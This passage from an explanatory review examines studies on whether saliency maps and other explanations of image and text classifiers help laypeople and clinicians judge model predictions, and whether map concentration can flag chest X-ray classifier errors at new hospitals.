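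On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence reached 89%, so they must have been able to tell some of its mistakes from its correct answers. Adding highlighted words gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the prediction and confidence alone, even when a researcher picked the most convincing phrases by hand, so the quality of LIME's maps was probably not the main problem.

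On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On book reviews, it raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of the model's mistakes there were obvious to people. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those predictions less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

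Bansal and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explanations had helped, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to predicting low blood oxygen. In all eight, the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In the blood oxygen study, the AUC was 0.66 for people alone, 0.78 for people with the model and 0.81 for the model alone.

Such gains still matter where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, which is why Lai and Tan studied the problem. But people may not need a heatmap to follow a good model more often. In the hotel experiment, one sentence about the model's accuracy worked at least as well. A weakness of this method is that people also followed the model more when the sentence gave its accuracy as only 50%. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

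### Checking labels on photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 people more directly. Each participant saw a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. One set of photographs covered the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the other covered 120 breeds of dog. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had imperceptibly altered the image to make the network mislabel it.

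Some participants also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a removal method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw a map from a program that marks the most prominent object in any picture without using the network. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network found most similar.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
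|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three kinds of map did not differ significantly on ImageNet, so maps that explained the network gave people no measurable advantage over maps that just marked the object. For dogs, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs made people perform significantly worse. The maps usually marked a large part of the dog's body, which doesn't help a layperson tell one breed from another.

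The results for heatmaps look better when the mix of images is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw the best heatmap reached 88.8%. The four-point gain is encouraging, but the map of the most prominent object also beat the rule by at least six points, so much of the gain may come from drawing people's attention to the object. On images of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

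The study also found that, for Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, the correlation between how well a map located the object and how often people judged the label correctly was never above 0.22. Researchers who choose a heatmap method by its score on the pointing game may therefore choose one that is no better at helping people.

### Learning to predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps teach people how a model behaves. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so participants couldn't read the answer off a map. Another group studied maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model.

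The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a network that distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson. The third used an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's output in the last test.

| Studied with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
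|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Across all three tests, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image helped significantly with the huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and none of the methods helped with the foxes.

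Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map is bright on snow, the viewer immediately understands the rule, but if it is bright on a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, other differences between them could also explain the pattern, but the explanation fits the dog results in Nguyen and colleagues' study and Ludwig and Mullainathan's objection about a cat's whiskers.

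Colin and colleagues measured each method's faithfulness with a deletion test and found that it was only weakly related to how useful the maps were to people, and if anything negatively. This shows that a good deletion score can't replace a study with people. It doesn't show that people are better off with unfaithful maps, because the deletion test has faults of its own.

The husky result is a success for heatmaps, similar to the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse photographs. In both cases, the model relied on something that a person could recognise and name as soon as the heatmap highlighted it. However, the husky result is about understanding the model, since participants didn't have to decide which animal was in the picture.

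### Doctors and heatmaps

In 2019, Sayres and colleagues tested whether a network's grades and integrated gradients maps helped eye doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, doctors graded more accurately with this help. They were slower at first but became faster and more confident with practice, especially when they had both grades and maps. However, their accuracy fell for patients who didn't have the disease. In a screening programme where most patients are healthy, that loss could outweigh the gain.

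A study of 35 neurosurgeons measured the effect of the map separately from that of the prediction. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the map's additional gain was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates this study as one of only eight, 15.7% of those it assessed, with a low risk of bias. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy, but it didn't test whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

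Doctors most need a warning when the model is wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that situation, using a deliberately biased model in a randomised study. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) note in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm the model did.

Doctors don't always like the maps, either. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects a group of muscle diseases in MRI scans with 94.8% accuracy. The researchers surveyed seven radiologists about heatmaps for five scans. In a few comments, the radiologists called a map "meaningful" or "fairly useful", but in most they said the maps had little diagnostic value. They complained that the maps were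 too generic, marked areas outside the muscles and missed parts of the diseased tissue. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas.

Five of the seven radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned that way. Their doubts about the maps seem justified. Only about 30% of the relevance fell inside the areas that a senior radiologist had outlined, and blurring the highest-scoring pixels changed the prediction barely more than blurring the lowest-scoring ones. But the model they distrusted was correct about 95% of the time. A poor heatmap could lead doctors to reject good predictions, although this survey can't show that, because the radiologists didn't make diagnoses with and without the model.

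### Spotting errors at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether heatmaps could be used to warn that a prediction is wrong. If wrong predictions come with odd-looking heatmaps, a program could flag them without knowing the correct diagnosis. This would be especially useful when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, since X-ray models often rely on shortcuts that work only where they were trained.

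Researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays. They tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two Hanoi hospitals treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, checking each X-ray for up to twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

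The maps often pointed to the wrong place. For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most typical point of each finding, their point was inside the area 88.8% of the time.

To turn each map into a possible warning signal, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

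$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's relevance inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 96% of the relevance, $E$ is 1.6. A map with the same brightness everywhere has an $E$ of 1. For the convolutional network, the median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false flags.

The researchers then tested whether $E$ could separate correct flags from false ones. The AUC here measures how well a score ranks correct flags above false ones. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and the threshold for raising a flag. The last column shows the result of adding $E$ to a detector, fitted on NIH data, that already used confidence and the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The figures are for the convolutional network.

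| Site | AUC of confidence | AUC of $E$ | Change from adding $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the changes ranged from 0.000 to +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the study rules out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. A class activation map only rearranges the class score, so it can't provide an independent check on how strong the evidence is. It could still have helped by showing that the evidence was in the wrong place, but the evidence for a false alarm was usually in the chest too.

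Adding $E$ made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship between map concentration and correctness was reversed there. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false than other flags with the same confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of a false flag. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of it came from the different mix of findings at each site, because $E$ was nearly useless for most individual findings. The NIH labels also came from a program that reads radiology reports, so some of the "false" flags may have been correct.

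Refitting the detector with labelled X-rays from each site helped to find missed diseases, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons outside the NIH, but it didn't make $E$ useful for finding false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues think hospitals should use their labelled X-rays to adjust the model's thresholds instead. With the NIH thresholds, the convolutional network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays well. Confidence was a modest guide, but more reliable than $E$. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ reduced it to 50.3%.

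The study did not test how radiologists would use the maps. $E$ is also much cruder than a radiologist's judgement, because it treats every part of the chest alike. If a map for a collapsed lung were brightest on the heart, $E$ would be high, but a radiologist would see that something was wrong. However, a radiologist who rejected every flag whose map was brightest outside the finding would have discarded 31% of the convolutional network's correct flags at Stanford.
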